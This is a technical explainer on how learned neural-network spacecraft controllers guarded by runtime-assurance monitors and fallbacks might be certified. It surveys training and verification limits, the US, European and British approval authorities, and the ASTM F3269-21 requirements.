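# Certifying learned spacecraft controllers that are protected by runtime assurance

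## What a learned spacecraft controller is and why it is hard to certify

A spacecraft controller is the software that turns measurements of a vehicle's position, motion and orientation into commands for its thrusters, reaction wheels and other actuators. Engineers normally write it as a control law, a formula with a handful of constants that they choose by analysis. In a learned controller, the formula comes from training instead. It is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of multiplications and additions with a simple nonlinear function between them. An optimisation program sets the network's thousands of constants, called weights, by trial and error in a simulator. Such networks have already flown in space. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that replaced the standard motion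 control of Astrobee, a NASA robot that floats inside the International Space Station. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced that another had controlled the orientation of a small satellite.

Those were experiments, and there is no settled way to approve a learned controller for routine use close to another spacecraft. The leading proposal is runtime assurance, which adds a monitor, a switch and a simpler controller that takes over from the network before the vehicle enters an unsafe state.

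Certifying a learned spacecraft controller means giving the approving authority enough evidence that it can accept the controller for a stated use, within stated safety limits. These limits are bounds the vehicle must not cross, such as a keep-out distance or a maximum closing speed. Spacecraft have no equivalent of an airliner's type certificate, which is a regulator's finding that the design meets a published code of airworthiness requirements. Instead, the authority responsible for a mission accepts the risk of a particular vehicle doing a particular job. Which authority that is depends on the owner, the licence and what the vehicle will fly near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as determining whether a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards. It distinguishes certification from verification, which checks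 a system against its requirements, and from assurance, which is justified confidence that the system works as intended.

### Where a network can sit

Engineers divide the work of flying a spacecraft into guidance, navigation and control. Navigation estimates where the vehicle is and how it is moving, guidance chooses a path, and control produces the forces and torques that keep the vehicle on it. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into more layers. A mission planner picks tasks based on an operator's intent. A path planner turns the tasks into waypoints, a trajectory layer turns the waypoints into position or attitude commands, and a low-level controller turns those into thrust or wheel speeds. The layers run as feedback loops, correcting the next command based on what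 the vehicle actually did.

A network can fill almost any of these places. On a shoebox-sized satellite, Hobbs and colleagues tested a network that chose attitude waypoints for the existing attitude control system to follow. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that worked at the lowest level of control on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite. Once a second, it sent torque commands to three reaction wheels, the flywheels whose acceleration turns a satellite the opposite way. A docking network typically commands thrust. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 203 papers, also found networks with smaller roles, which only adjust a conventional controller or give an optimiser its starting guess. In the docking example of *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback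 Systems* (2026), a linear controller computes the main command and the network adds a correction to it.

The layer determines how much harm a bad command can do. A pointing error may deprive the solar panels of sunlight or break the radio link, which operators can usually manage, but a translation error near another spacecraft can cause a collision. The layer also determines what a guard can control. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guard with access only to the waypoints has few ways to enforce torque or velocity limits directly and tends to intervene unnecessarily.

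### Training, and the gap between simulator and orbit

Nearly all of these networks come from reinforcement learning. At each time step the simulator supplies an observation, the network returns a command, and the simulator advances the physics and returns a number, the reward, which scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights θ to raise the expected total

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

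where r_t is the reward at step t, H is the number of steps and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The expectation runs over many simulated episodes. InnoCube's wheel network went through 500 million time steps in its initial training. Afterwards the engineers freeze the weights, and from then on identical observations produce identical commands. The finished product is small, typically two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units according to Hobbs and colleagues, and a modest flight processor can run it easily. Freezing helps the approver a good deal, since the network that flies is the network that engineers tested.

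The 𝔼 in the formula means that training optimises an average, while a safety limit applies to every flight. Designers can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the vehicle crosses a limit, but Lu and colleagues point out that this encourages compliance without enforcing it. A constrained Markov decision process is more principled and puts a ceiling on the expected accumulated cost of violations. But this ceiling also applies to an average, so individual trajectories can break the safety limit while the average stays below the ceiling. Even a training run that met its objective perfectly would therefore not give the approver a guarantee that any particular flight will stay within its limits.

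All of this happens inside a simulator, which differs from reality in ways that nobody has fully listed. The InnoCube team used the standard precaution, domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions so that the network cannot depend on any single version of them. They varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% per axis and increased the measured sensor noise by a fifth, but several problems still surprised them. Before launch, they learned that wheel-speed estimates could be inaccurate below about 350 revolutions per minute. In orbit, they found that the satellite had an unexpectedly strong residual magnetic dipole, which twists it against the Earth's field. The safety limits also changed after launch. Wheels that could reach 16,400 revolutions per minute in training had to stay under 1,000 in the first test, and under 500 on one axis, and torque was clipped as well.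 The network still brought the satellite to within one degree of its target on all three axes in 114 seconds. However, training had not included the clipping, and one successful manoeuvre is weak evidence of how the next will go.

### A docking policy with no monitor

Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) trained a policy, which maps observations to commands, to dock a small refuelling spacecraft with its client. Their paper, *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, comes from the European Space Agency's (ESA) 2026 guidance, navigation and control conference. They imposed seventeen operational limits, modelled on ESA's close-proximity guidelines, the vehicles' interfaces and resource budgets. One limit keeps the vehicle inside an approach corridor with a half-angle of 30 degrees, and another caps the closing speed according to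 range. When a simulated approach broke a limit, the simulator could end the episode immediately, with a probability that depended on the size of the breach, so the policy lost any remaining reward. An approver would have to assess the deployed controller, a single feedforward network of 75,273 parameters with "no supervisory monitor".

The policy captured the client in 78.7 ± 21.1% of episodes. For comparison, the team ran a linear-quadratic regulator along a planned glideslope. This textbook controller, which minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort, captured the client every time but broke limits on 33.1% of time steps. The policy's aggregate violation rate was a third of that.

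An approver could fairly conclude that, in that simulator, this training method produces policies that respect limits better than that regulator does. But the regulator is a weak baseline, because its quadratic cost function cannot express those limits. A conventional controller designed to respect them might do much better.

If both rates count time steps, a third of 33.1% means that the vehicle is outside a bound it should never cross in about 11% of steps, or one in nine. On that basis, neither controller is acceptable alone. An aggregate over seventeen limits also doesn't distinguish slightly exceeding a resource budget from approaching far too fast in the last metre. The approver would want the rate and the worst margin for each limit, as well as how the missed captures ended, since drifting harmlessly past the client and striking it both count as misses.

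The "± 21.1" probably describes the spread between separately trained networks, since a single pass-or-fail outcome with a 78.7% chance of success has a larger standard deviation, about 41 percentage points. If so, the 78.7% average describes the training method, and the one network that flies could perform far better or far worse.

More simulation would help up to a point. If n independent simulated dockings produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 clean runs support a claim of about one in a thousand. Commercial aviation has a much stricter standard, reserving "extremely improbable" for failures that occur about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by trials alone would take about three billion clean hours. A spacecraft authority need not ask for so much, and a simulator that runs thousands of orbits in parallel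 can complete many trials quickly. But every such bound holds only for the simulator. After enough runs, the remaining doubt is about how accurately the simulator models dipoles and wheel-speed estimates, and more runs of the same model would not reduce it.

### Why code assurance and formal proof fall short

Engineers conventionally assure flight software by examining and testing its code rather than by using statistics. They write requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, review that code, and run tests until they have exercised its statements and branches, a measure called structural coverage. This works for software that people wrote as rules because the behaviour is in the code, and a branch that no test has reached may contain a case that nobody considered.

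The code of a feedforward network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the nonlinear function. One docking run would execute every line of it, but full coverage would show only that the loop works, and the same loop with different weights could fly the vehicle into its client. Tracing the requirements to individual weights also fails, because staying inside the 30-degree corridor depends on all 75,273 of them acting together. By contrast, InnoCube's ordinary controller has two gains and a scaling factor for one axis, and an engineer can say what each does and work out how the satellite responds if one of them changes.

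In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues identify another weakness in standard spacecraft testing. Test teams often feed flight software recorded data to check that it runs correctly on the flight hardware. Recorded data do not change in response to the controller's commands, so a controller that would react to the effects of a small error by making a larger one will still pass.

Formal verification would be ideal because it covers every state in a region instead of a sample. The common method, reachability analysis, begins with a set of starting states. The tool bounds the commands the network could give from anywhere in that set, uses the equations of motion to calculate where the whole set could move, and encloses the result in a simple shape such as a box. It repeats this for each time step, and if no box touches an unsafe state, the proof is complete. However, each box is slightly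 too large, and the excess accumulates. Eventually the boxes overlap the unsafe region whether or not any real trajectory would, and the analysis is inconclusive.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tested six tools, including a new one it introduces, on discrete-time versions of a standard set of problems. One is a highly simplified spacecraft docking problem, with motion in a plane, four state variables, linear dynamics, and a network with two layers of 256 units. The tools had to prove that the spacecraft obeys a speed limit for forty one-second steps. Two could not accept the network's activation function, and the other four failed to reach a verdict. Forty seconds is also only a small part of the docking. The speed limit tightens as the spacecraft gets closer, so a spacecraft that obeyed it would need at least 340 seconds to arrive, even from the nearest starting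 position. Three of the tools did certify an attitude controller with six state variables, over a horizon of three seconds.

Proofs exist for particular networks. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that an Air Force team and researchers at Stanford proved that one planar docking network always docks eventually from anywhere in a bounded region and never arrives above the safe speed. The paper treats this result as state of the art, but also as a sign that current methods are limited to small observation and action spaces with fairly simple dynamics. The policy of Arora and colleagues controls motion in six degrees of freedom, and that motion alone has at least twelve state variables. None of Akinwande's six tools could reach a verdict on the twelve-state quadrotor in the same benchmark set.

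### Runtime assurance and what it offers

Runtime assurance aims to keep the spacecraft safe without requiring proof that the network is safe. In one control step of a docking approach, for example, independently verified sensors and navigation software estimate the vehicle's state, and everything else depends on that estimate. The learned controller uses it to propose a thrust command. In parallel, the fallback, which is a verified controller or a fixed manoeuvre such as a retreat, produces its own command. The monitor checks whether the state and the proposed command are still acceptable. In the strict version, this means that the fallback could take over at the next step and still respect every safety limit. If the check passes, the switch sends the network's command to the thrusters; otherwise it sends the fallback's. A variant called a safety filter changes the network's command as little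 as possible instead of replacing it.

The design descends from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to make industrial control software safer to upgrade, a purpose unrelated to neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addressed factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. The standard protection, in which several identical computers vote on each output, did not help with upgrades. The old version would outvote the new one if only a minority of the computers had been upgraded, and a bug in the new version could determine the output if a majority had. Simplex let the old and new controllers produce different outputs and instead checked the state of the plant, which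 had to stay clear of "mishap states" involving damage or injury. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied it to a vapour-deposition system of the kind that semiconductor makers use.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later explained the principle with the example of an engineer who can prove a slow sorting routine correct but not a fast one. The engineer allows the fast routine only to rearrange the items, checks whether the result is in order, and runs the slow routine if the check fails or time runs out. The output is then correct even if the fast routine is faulty. Control commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha instead checks whether the state that follows the command would still be within the simple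 controller's stability margin. He gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its elaborate normal control software should keep the aircraft within the envelope of a secondary controller, which is based on the older and well-understood control laws of the 747.

With runtime assurance, an approver needs proofs about a few small components instead of the large learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues observe in their 2021 tutorial that the safety argument does not get harder as the learned controller grows, and that the team need not repeat it after retraining. The small components must be correct, however. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component always runs on time, and that it functions correctly under every fault in the assumed fault model. The proofs also assume a model of the vehicle, and the guarantee no longer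 holds where the real vehicle differs significantly from that model, so the gap between simulator and orbit is smaller but still matters. Hobbs and colleagues state explicitly that a designer using runtime assurance still needs some confidence in the primary controller.

The regulator cannot serve as the docking policy's fallback, even though it captured every time, because it breaks limits on a third of its steps. The designers would need another fallback, perhaps a controller that holds position or backs away, and would have to show that it respects the relevant limits from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. Runtime assurance would not help with the one approach in five that ends without a capture, and each intervention could well add to that number.

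## Who approves a spacecraft's control software, and under what authority

Before a team writes a safety case for a learned controller, it has to find out whose approval it needs. Several agencies divide oversight of private American spacecraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers the danger to the public during launch and re-entry, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers radio interference and debris, and the Commerce Department licenses cameras that image the Earth. None of them has traditionally examined the software that steers the spacecraft between launch and re-entry. For a government mission, the agency that owns the mission also accepts its risk and can demand whatever evidence it wants.

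### Launch and re-entry under Part 450

The FAA licenses commercial launches and re-entries under Part 450 of its regulations, in force since March 2021. It had issued 14 of these licences by about March 2026, when the five-year transition from the older rules ended, according to AVweb's *FAA Streamlines Licensing For Commercial Space Launches*. Part 450 mainly protects people uninvolved in the flight. The expected number of casualties among the general public must not exceed 0.0001 per launch, and no member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty (Federal Register text, reposted by Justia, 2020). A rocket whose guidance fails fairly often can therefore still get a licence, provided that its failures very rarely hurt anybody.

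Section 450.141, on computing systems, requires the operator to identify any software or data that could endanger the public by working as intended, by misbehaving or by not working at all. The operator must then rate each item's criticality, which combines the severity of the hazard with the software's degree of control over it, and match the rigour of development and testing to that rating. Safety-critical items need a test team independent of the developers, and nobody may approve their own work. The section does not mention neural networks or training, and CustomsMobile's *Computing systems*, a repost of the rule checked in February 2026, has the same wording. But "software or data" plainly covers a file of trained weights, so a learned controller that could endanger the public falls under the section like any other program.

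The FAA explains how to comply in its advisory circular *Computing System Safety* (2021), which it still lists as active. The circular is not binding, and applicants may propose other methods. It gives three ways to mitigate a software risk: reduce the severity of the hazard, reduce the software's degree of control over it, or verify that the control is correct. Learned controllers do badly on verification. Runtime assurance reduces their degree of control, and the FAA already has a scale that gives credit for this.

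The scale comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. Software is in the top category, "autonomous", when it controls hazardous hardware and nothing else could safely detect a problem and intervene. It is "semi-autonomous" when independent safety mechanisms have time to do so. The next category down requires redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition, and a separate entity that completes the command. A developer with a sound monitor and fallback could therefore argue that the network needs less scrutiny than it would without them.

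The protection then comes under scrutiny instead, because the FAA's list of safety items includes software that detects or responds to safety-related faults. If the network and its protection share a computer, the partition between them becomes a safety requirement, and the applicant must test it to the standard of the most critical function on that hardware. The circular also offers sample requirements from aerospace practice, including that critical code should have decision logic that is easy to follow. A monitor consisting of a few inequalities could meet that requirement, unlike the 75,273-parameter docking policy of Arora and colleagues.

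Applicants may instead rate software by counting faults. An item is "zero fault tolerant" if a single fault in it could cause harm, and "single fault tolerant" if harm would take two independent faults. For a learned controller, it can be unclear what counts as a fault. If an unsafe command from the network is a fault, a network with one layer of protection is single fault tolerant. But if the network proposes unsafe commands on ordinary approaches, an assessor could reasonably treat them as normal operation, since they result from its training. A single fault in the protection could then cause harm, so the system would be zero fault tolerant. The applicant should settle this with the assessor before choosing an architecture, because the answer could determine how many protective layers the vehicle needs.

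Part 450 also lets an applicant depart from most of its requirements, but not its limits on public risk, by showing "clearly and convincingly" that an alternative is equally safe. This is the most natural option for a learned component that cannot satisfy a requirement written for ordinary code.

Once the FAA has granted the licence, the operator decides whether to fly. Its mission director gives final approval and must address every concern raised by a safety official who has direct access to the director. The FAA limits the risk to the public, and the operator accepts the risk to its own mission.

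These rules are under revision. An executive order of 13 August 2025 directed the Secretary of Transportation to "reevaluate, amend, or rescind" Part 450 (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026). In October 2026 the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, announced five proposed rules that would, among other changes, give operators more flexibility in showing an equivalent level of safety. The announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*, does not mention learned software.

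On 9 November the FAA published three proposals on protection against accidents with multiple casualties, with comments due by 9 December. One would let operators disable flight abort during one phase of a flight and re-enable it for a later one. At present, an operator can stop relying on flight abort only if the conditions for doing so hold for the rest of the flight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, reports that a larger overhaul of licensing is due in 2027. For now, applicants must work from the existing rules, and none of the announced changes would create a separate route for learned controllers.

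### Autonomous flight termination as a precedent

Regulators already accept one arrangement that closely resembles runtime assurance. A large rocket's guidance is too complicated to guarantee that it will never steer toward a town, so the rocket carries a separate flight safety system that ends the flight if it strays. For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched the tracking data and sent the destruct command by radio. On newer rockets, an autonomous onboard system makes the decision. SpaceX's Falcon 9 began flying with one in 2017.

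The decision logic in the FAA circular's sample requirements is simple. The software computes where the vehicle would land if its thrust stopped immediately and there were no air, then compares that point with a polygon that analysts drew before the flight. They size the polygon so that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties. Another sample requirement bars other software from using the flight safety system's memory or processor. This logic doesn't depend on how the guidance works, so a team could replace the guidance with a neural network without changing the monitor's rules, although it would have to redo the analysis of how the vehicle might fail.

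Part 450 also addresses several problems that the designer of a docking monitor will face. The safety system must abort the flight when valid real-time data show that the vehicle has crossed a limit. It must also abort as the vehicle approaches conditions that could disable the safety system, if continuing to fly could then break a limit. Part 450 also requires a rule for lost tracking data, limits that allow for the delay between a violation and the system's activation, and a risk analysis that includes failure of the safety system.

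How reliable a flight safety system must be depends on the conditional expected casualties, the number expected if a given failure happens. If this exceeds 0.01 for any reasonably foreseeable failure, the operator needs a "highly reliable" system. The part on the vehicle and any part on the ground must then each have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, according to Justia's copy of the rule. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough, and the FAA's draft *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) proposed 0.900 at 95% confidence. Below 0.001, the operator does not need a flight safety system for this purpose.

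Testing alone could hardly establish the higher figure. As with the simulated dockings, a claim of one failure in a thousand needs about 3,000 clean trials. The exact number is the smallest n for which a system with a reliability of exactly 0.999 would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial:

$$0.999^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2994.2$$

That requires 2,995 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials. The lower grade, at 0.900, would require only 29 trials without a failure.

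Operators meet the requirement in other ways. The older launch rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), set the same figure and required an analysis demonstrating the "predicted reliability". The current rule combines a design reliability with "commensurate design, analysis, and testing". For the lower grade, the FAA proposed treating 0.900 as met if the operator follows the draft's design requirements, tests the components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight.

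Such an argument is credible for batteries, receivers and explosive charges, because engineers know how they fail and can add redundancy, but it would be much weaker for a network whose failure modes nobody can list. The draft also leaves out the software in an autonomous termination unit, which operators typically handle under a separate military test-range standard. An applicant who cites 0.999 as a precedent should therefore not present it as a measured probability that the decision software is correct.

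The precedent is good evidence that a regulator can approve a vehicle whose main controller it does not fully trust, if an independent monitor with simple rules protects the public. It is much weaker evidence about the fallback, because flight termination ends the flight. A rocket breaking up over an empty ocean is acceptable for the people the FAA is protecting, but not for a crew on board. The draft circular excludes crewed vehicles that must instead show, through a hazard analysis, that a hazard to the public is extremely remote.

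Near a space station, shutting down a spacecraft's engines could leave it drifting towards the station, and destroying the spacecraft would shower the station with debris. A docking fallback therefore has to keep flying the spacecraft until it is somewhere safe. The fallback needs thrusters, power and a position estimate to do this, and it probably shares them with the learned controller. One requirement in Part 450 does transfer directly. Flight safety limits must avoid aborts that would leave the public at greater collective risk than continued flight. A docking monitor likewise needs to avoid triggering a retreat that is more dangerous than continuing, as a sudden retreat in the last metre may be.

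The two systems may also be triggered at very different rates. Suppose a protection system fails one time in a thousand when it is needed, and a rocket needs it on one flight in fifty. The protection would then fail in an emergency on about one flight in 50,000. If a learned docking controller triggered an equally reliable system ten times per approach, that system would fail on about one approach in a hundred, assuming independent failures. Not every failure would cause a collision, but an approver can't judge the protection without knowing how often the network triggers it.

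### The gap in orbit

The FAA classes a satellite as a payload, and the launch licence does not cover what the satellite does after the rocket releases it. For a capsule that returns to Earth, the re-entry licence begins with the activities in orbit that establish whether the vehicle is ready to return and that are critical to public safety during the descent. Neither licence covers the weeks in between, including any docking.

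The FAA reviews each private payload before launch. The owner must describe the payload's size, mass, hazardous materials, orbits and intended operations, including its planned disposal. After consulting the Defense and State Departments and, where relevant, NASA, the agency decides whether the launch would endanger public health, property, national security or the country's treaty obligations. Control software is not on the standard list of required information, but the FAA can request anything else it needs for that decision, which could in principle include the design of a docking controller. The review excludes payloads that the US government owns or operates and matters that the FCC or the Commerce Department regulates.

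The FCC's authority comes from the radio licence that practically every private American satellite needs, which it uses to enforce rules on debris. An applicant has to estimate the probability of colliding with large objects, explain how the satellite will leave orbit, and disclose any planned operations close to other spacecraft, along with the measures that reduce the risk of collision. A company could describe its monitor and fallback in that disclosure. But the FCC does not review flight code or certify that a controller will keep a spacecraft outside a keep-out zone, and it has no separate procedure for learned software. The Commerce Department's remote-sensing licence is even less relevant, because it governs images of the Earth and exempts instruments such as star trackers that a satellite uses mainly to navigate or point itself.

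The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and continually supervise their private companies' space activities. American officials have argued for years about who should do this for missions such as satellite servicing, which no existing licence fully covers. The August 2025 order told the Secretary of Commerce to propose, within 150 days, a process for authorising such missions individually. The FAA's proposals of late 2026 deal with launch and re-entry, so they don't cover these missions. A company planning a close approach should therefore ask the Office of Space Commerce which process applies when it files, and whether anyone there will examine its control software.

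When no agency examines the software, the operator decides whether the controller is safe enough. The owner of the other spacecraft can impose conditions by contract, and insurers can refuse cover or charge more. The United States remains internationally liable for damage in orbit that is its companies' fault, so the government bears part of the risk even if none of its engineers has assessed the controller.

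### NASA and the US military

NASA has a clear line of authority for its own missions. The programme or project manager proposes to accept a risk, but technical authorities must agree that it is acceptable. These are specialists in engineering, safety and crew health who report outside the project. If the risk is to people, those people or their representatives must also consent. Technical specialists therefore assess the case for a learned controller, and a disagreement can go up the chain to NASA's senior leadership.

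Vehicles that carry NASA crews also need a human rating, which certifies that the system can carry people safely on a defined type of mission. The requirements were written before learned controllers were practical and have no separate route for them, but two of the requirements suit runtime assurance. The system must be able to mitigate hazardous behaviour by critical software, and the crew must be able to override automation manually unless the override would itself cause a catastrophe.

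An uncrewed vehicle visiting the International Space Station must satisfy the station programme, which reviews the vehicle's hazards and controls its approach, but it does not need its own human rating. The protected regions around the station are an approach ellipsoid, which extends about two kilometres ahead and behind, and a keep-out sphere with a radius of 200 metres. The vehicle stops at agreed points and proceeds only when mission control gives permission. NASA classes a collision as a catastrophic hazard and normally requires that no combination of two failures or operator errors can cause one. The station programme and its international partners accept any remaining risk to the station.

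For the US military's own spacecraft, the size of a risk determines who can accept it. Under the Defense Department's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a programme executive officer can accept serious ones, and the military service's top acquisition official can accept high ones. Users' representatives must also agree to the acceptance of serious and high risks. MIL-STD-882E, a standard from 2012, provides the method for classifying risks. It categorises software by how much control it has, with no special category for learned controllers. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons addresses artificial intelligence, but it covers a servicing or inspection satellite only if the satellite is part of a weapon system.

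Under these military rules, the assessment of a controller's protection determines who may accept the risk. A learned docking controller with no independent safeguard could be a high risk, which only the top acquisition official may accept. If a verified fallback lowered the risk to medium, the programme manager could accept it.

### ESA, France, Britain and the European Union

The European Space Agency (ESA) approves its own missions in much the same way as NASA. A project passes through formal design, qualification and flight-readiness reviews, safety and quality staff have a reporting line outside the project, and management accepts the remaining risk. ESA projects tailor the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which in 2024 published a handbook on qualifying machine learning for space. The handbook offers guidance on learned software but does not impose requirements.

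France has one of the most technical national licensing systems. Under its 2008 law on space operations, the minister responsible for space authorises a mission after the national space agency, CNES, has checked it against a technical regulation. A 2024 revision added rules for services in orbit, so a French servicing company faces a kind of review that American law has lacked. The operator is liable for damage, and the state guarantees claims above a ceiling. The regulation has no separate approval route for a learned controller, so the applicant would have to show that the whole vehicle meets the ordinary safety rules.

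In Britain the Civil Aviation Authority licenses satellite operators under the Space Industry Act 2018 for activities carried out from the United Kingdom, and under the Outer Space Act 1986 for British operators abroad. Its assessors consider the safety of the whole mission, including close approaches, and can ask how the spacecraft avoids a collision. They have no dedicated procedure for neural networks either. Operators must normally carry insurance, and their licences normally cap what they owe the government if a claim arises. British assessors have more freedom than French ones to accept a new kind of argument, but applicants know less in advance about what will satisfy them.

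The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025 to replace differing national rules with common requirements on safety, resilience and environmental sustainability. National authorities would still authorise most operators, and foreign companies that provide space services in the EU would also have to comply. The rules would apply from 2030. National law still applies until the European Parliament and the member states adopt a text. The proposal deals mainly with issues such as collision avoidance, debris and cybersecurity, and has no certification scheme for learned spacecraft controllers. The EU's AI Act does not list spacecraft control as a high-risk use.

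### Two applicants

An American university that wants to test a learned pointing controller on a CubeSat with reaction wheels and no thrusters needs a launch and a radio licence. So does an American company whose servicing craft will use a learned controller to approach the International Space Station. No form for either project includes questions about neural networks.

| | CubeSat with learned pointing | Servicing craft approaching the station |
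|---|---|---|
| Worst likely result of a bad command | Loss of power, contact or the experiment | Collision with an occupied station |
| FAA | Payload review, with the rocket under its own licence | The same |
| FCC | Radio licence and debris information | The same, plus disclosure of close operations |
| Who can refuse the use of the controller in orbit | The university | NASA's station programme, with its partners |
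| Who accepts the remaining risk | The university | The station programme for station and crew; the company for its own vehicle |

The university can approve its own experiment. The launch company will want to know that the CubeSat cannot switch on early or damage other payloads, but has little reason to care how it points after deployment. A short internal case should be enough, showing that the conventional controller can take over, that the wheels stay within their speed limits, and that a tumbling satellite can recover power and contact. The InnoCube team, for example, capped the wheel speeds for its first test. More elaborate protection may still be worth adding to protect the mission, but no outside authority is likely to insist on it.

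Small changes to the plan would bring in other parties. If the satellite were deployed from the space station, NASA would first review the hazards to the crew. If it had thrusters, a bad command could alter its orbit, and the university would have to reconsider the collision risk it had described to the FCC.

The servicing company should consult NASA before it settles the design. The requirement to tolerate two failures will probably be the main difficulty. A learned controller with one independent layer of protection tolerates one fault at best under the fault-counting method, and none if the assessors treat the network's unsafe commands as normal operation. The company would need at least one more barrier, such as a separate collision-avoidance system or an abort command that the station's crew can send, and would have to show that each barrier works without the others. It could also propose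 a smaller role for the network at first, perhaps flying only outside the approach ellipsoid, and seek wider permission in stages.

Much of this scrutiny exists because NASA manages the station. If the same craft visited a privately owned station with no government crew, the station's owner would decide what evidence to require and could write the conditions into a contract. The FAA and FCC procedures described here would not by themselves let either agency decide whether the learned controller was safe enough to dock.

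## What existing standards require of the monitor, switch and fallback

No widely used spacecraft standard covers runtime assurance as a whole, so an applicant has to combine several documents. An aircraft standard describes the protective architecture, general software standards cover the code of the verified parts, and newer machine learning documents cover the network. These documents differ most on how much assurance the network needs when runtime assurance protects it.

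### The aircraft standard, F3269-21

The most specific document is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269-21. The unmanned aircraft committee of ASTM International, a consensus-based standards organisation, first published it in 2017 and rewrote it in 2021. F3269-21 applies to any "complex function" that has not been through accepted aerospace assurance, such as a neural network, a commercial autopilot with no available source code, or even a human pilot.

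Designers must put a monitor, a switch, at least one fallback, and an input manager that checks the data the others use around that function. The vehicle's safety assessment sets the assurance level for all of them. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that this is the level the guarded function itself would have needed. If a wrong thrust command could destroy a crewed vehicle, the monitor, switch and fallback would all need the highest level.

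The designers then define two boundaries. The outer one is the set of safety limits, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the monitor transfers control to the fallback. The designers must quantify all the delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and make the gap between the boundaries wide enough to allow for them.

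They must also work out where the protection is effective, which ASTM calls its coverage. Let D_RF,i be the states from which fallback i can provably keep the vehicle safe, and D_M,j the states in which monitor j can provably detect misbehaviour. The coverage is

$$D_{\mathrm{RTA}}=\Big(\bigcup_{i}D_{\mathrm{RF},i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_{j}D_{\mathrm{M},j}\Big)$$

and the designers must ensure that the vehicle uses the complex function only inside it. Suppose, considering distance alone, that a retreat manoeuvre works between 5 and 200 metres from the client, that holding position works between 20 and 1,000 metres, and that the monitor's camera works between 1 and 500 metres. The coverage runs from 5 to 500 metres. A conventional controller, with its own safety case, would have to fly the last 5 metres.

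The formula pools all the fallbacks before comparing them with the monitors, so a state counts as covered even if the only monitor that works there cannot trigger the only fallback that works there. Nagarajan and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring each operating point to have a monitor that can both detect the misbehaviour and trigger a suitable fallback. An applicant should therefore calculate coverage separately for each monitor and the fallbacks it can trigger, and then combine the results.

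#### Inputs, availability and switching

The monitor gets its inputs from the input manager, and the fallback may use only assured data from it. The input manager screens unassured readings for invalid or out-of-range values. It also compares all data, assured or not, with known models of behaviour, which ASTM calls dynamic consistency checking. For example, a range reading that jumps by two metres in one second when no thruster has fired is inconsistent with the equations of motion. A sensor bias that grows by a millimetre a second would be much harder to catch this way. The input manager must also report the accuracy, precision, update rate and delay of the data it passes on.

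A fallback's output must be available when the monitor selects it. If there are several fallbacks, the monitor needs a rule for choosing among those that are operational and suited to the situation. ASTM does not list what a fallback needs in orbit, such as enough propellant for a retreat. It recommends, but does not require, that a fallback warn the monitor when it cannot perform its function. A docking team should make that warning mandatory, because without it the monitor may take too long to choose an alternative when the retreat is unavailable.

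Only the monitor controls the switch, which passes commands to the vehicle from exactly one source at a time, so the network and the fallback cannot fire opposing thrusters. The designers must also prevent harmful transients when the source changes. For example, a fallback that started with an outdated estimate of the vehicle's rotation could cause one by firing thrusters hard to correct an error that no longer existed.

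Two common spacecraft designs are hard to fit to these rules. The first is a safety filter, which alters the network's command instead of choosing between two commands. A team could present the filter as a fallback that receives the network's command through the input manager, but the standard does not describe this arrangement, so the authority would have to accept the interpretation. The second design keeps the fallback in control permanently after the first trigger. ASTM requires monitors to support handing control back to the complex function, although its guidance notes that this may not always be desirable. A team that wants a permanent handover should agree this departure from the standard with the authority in advance.

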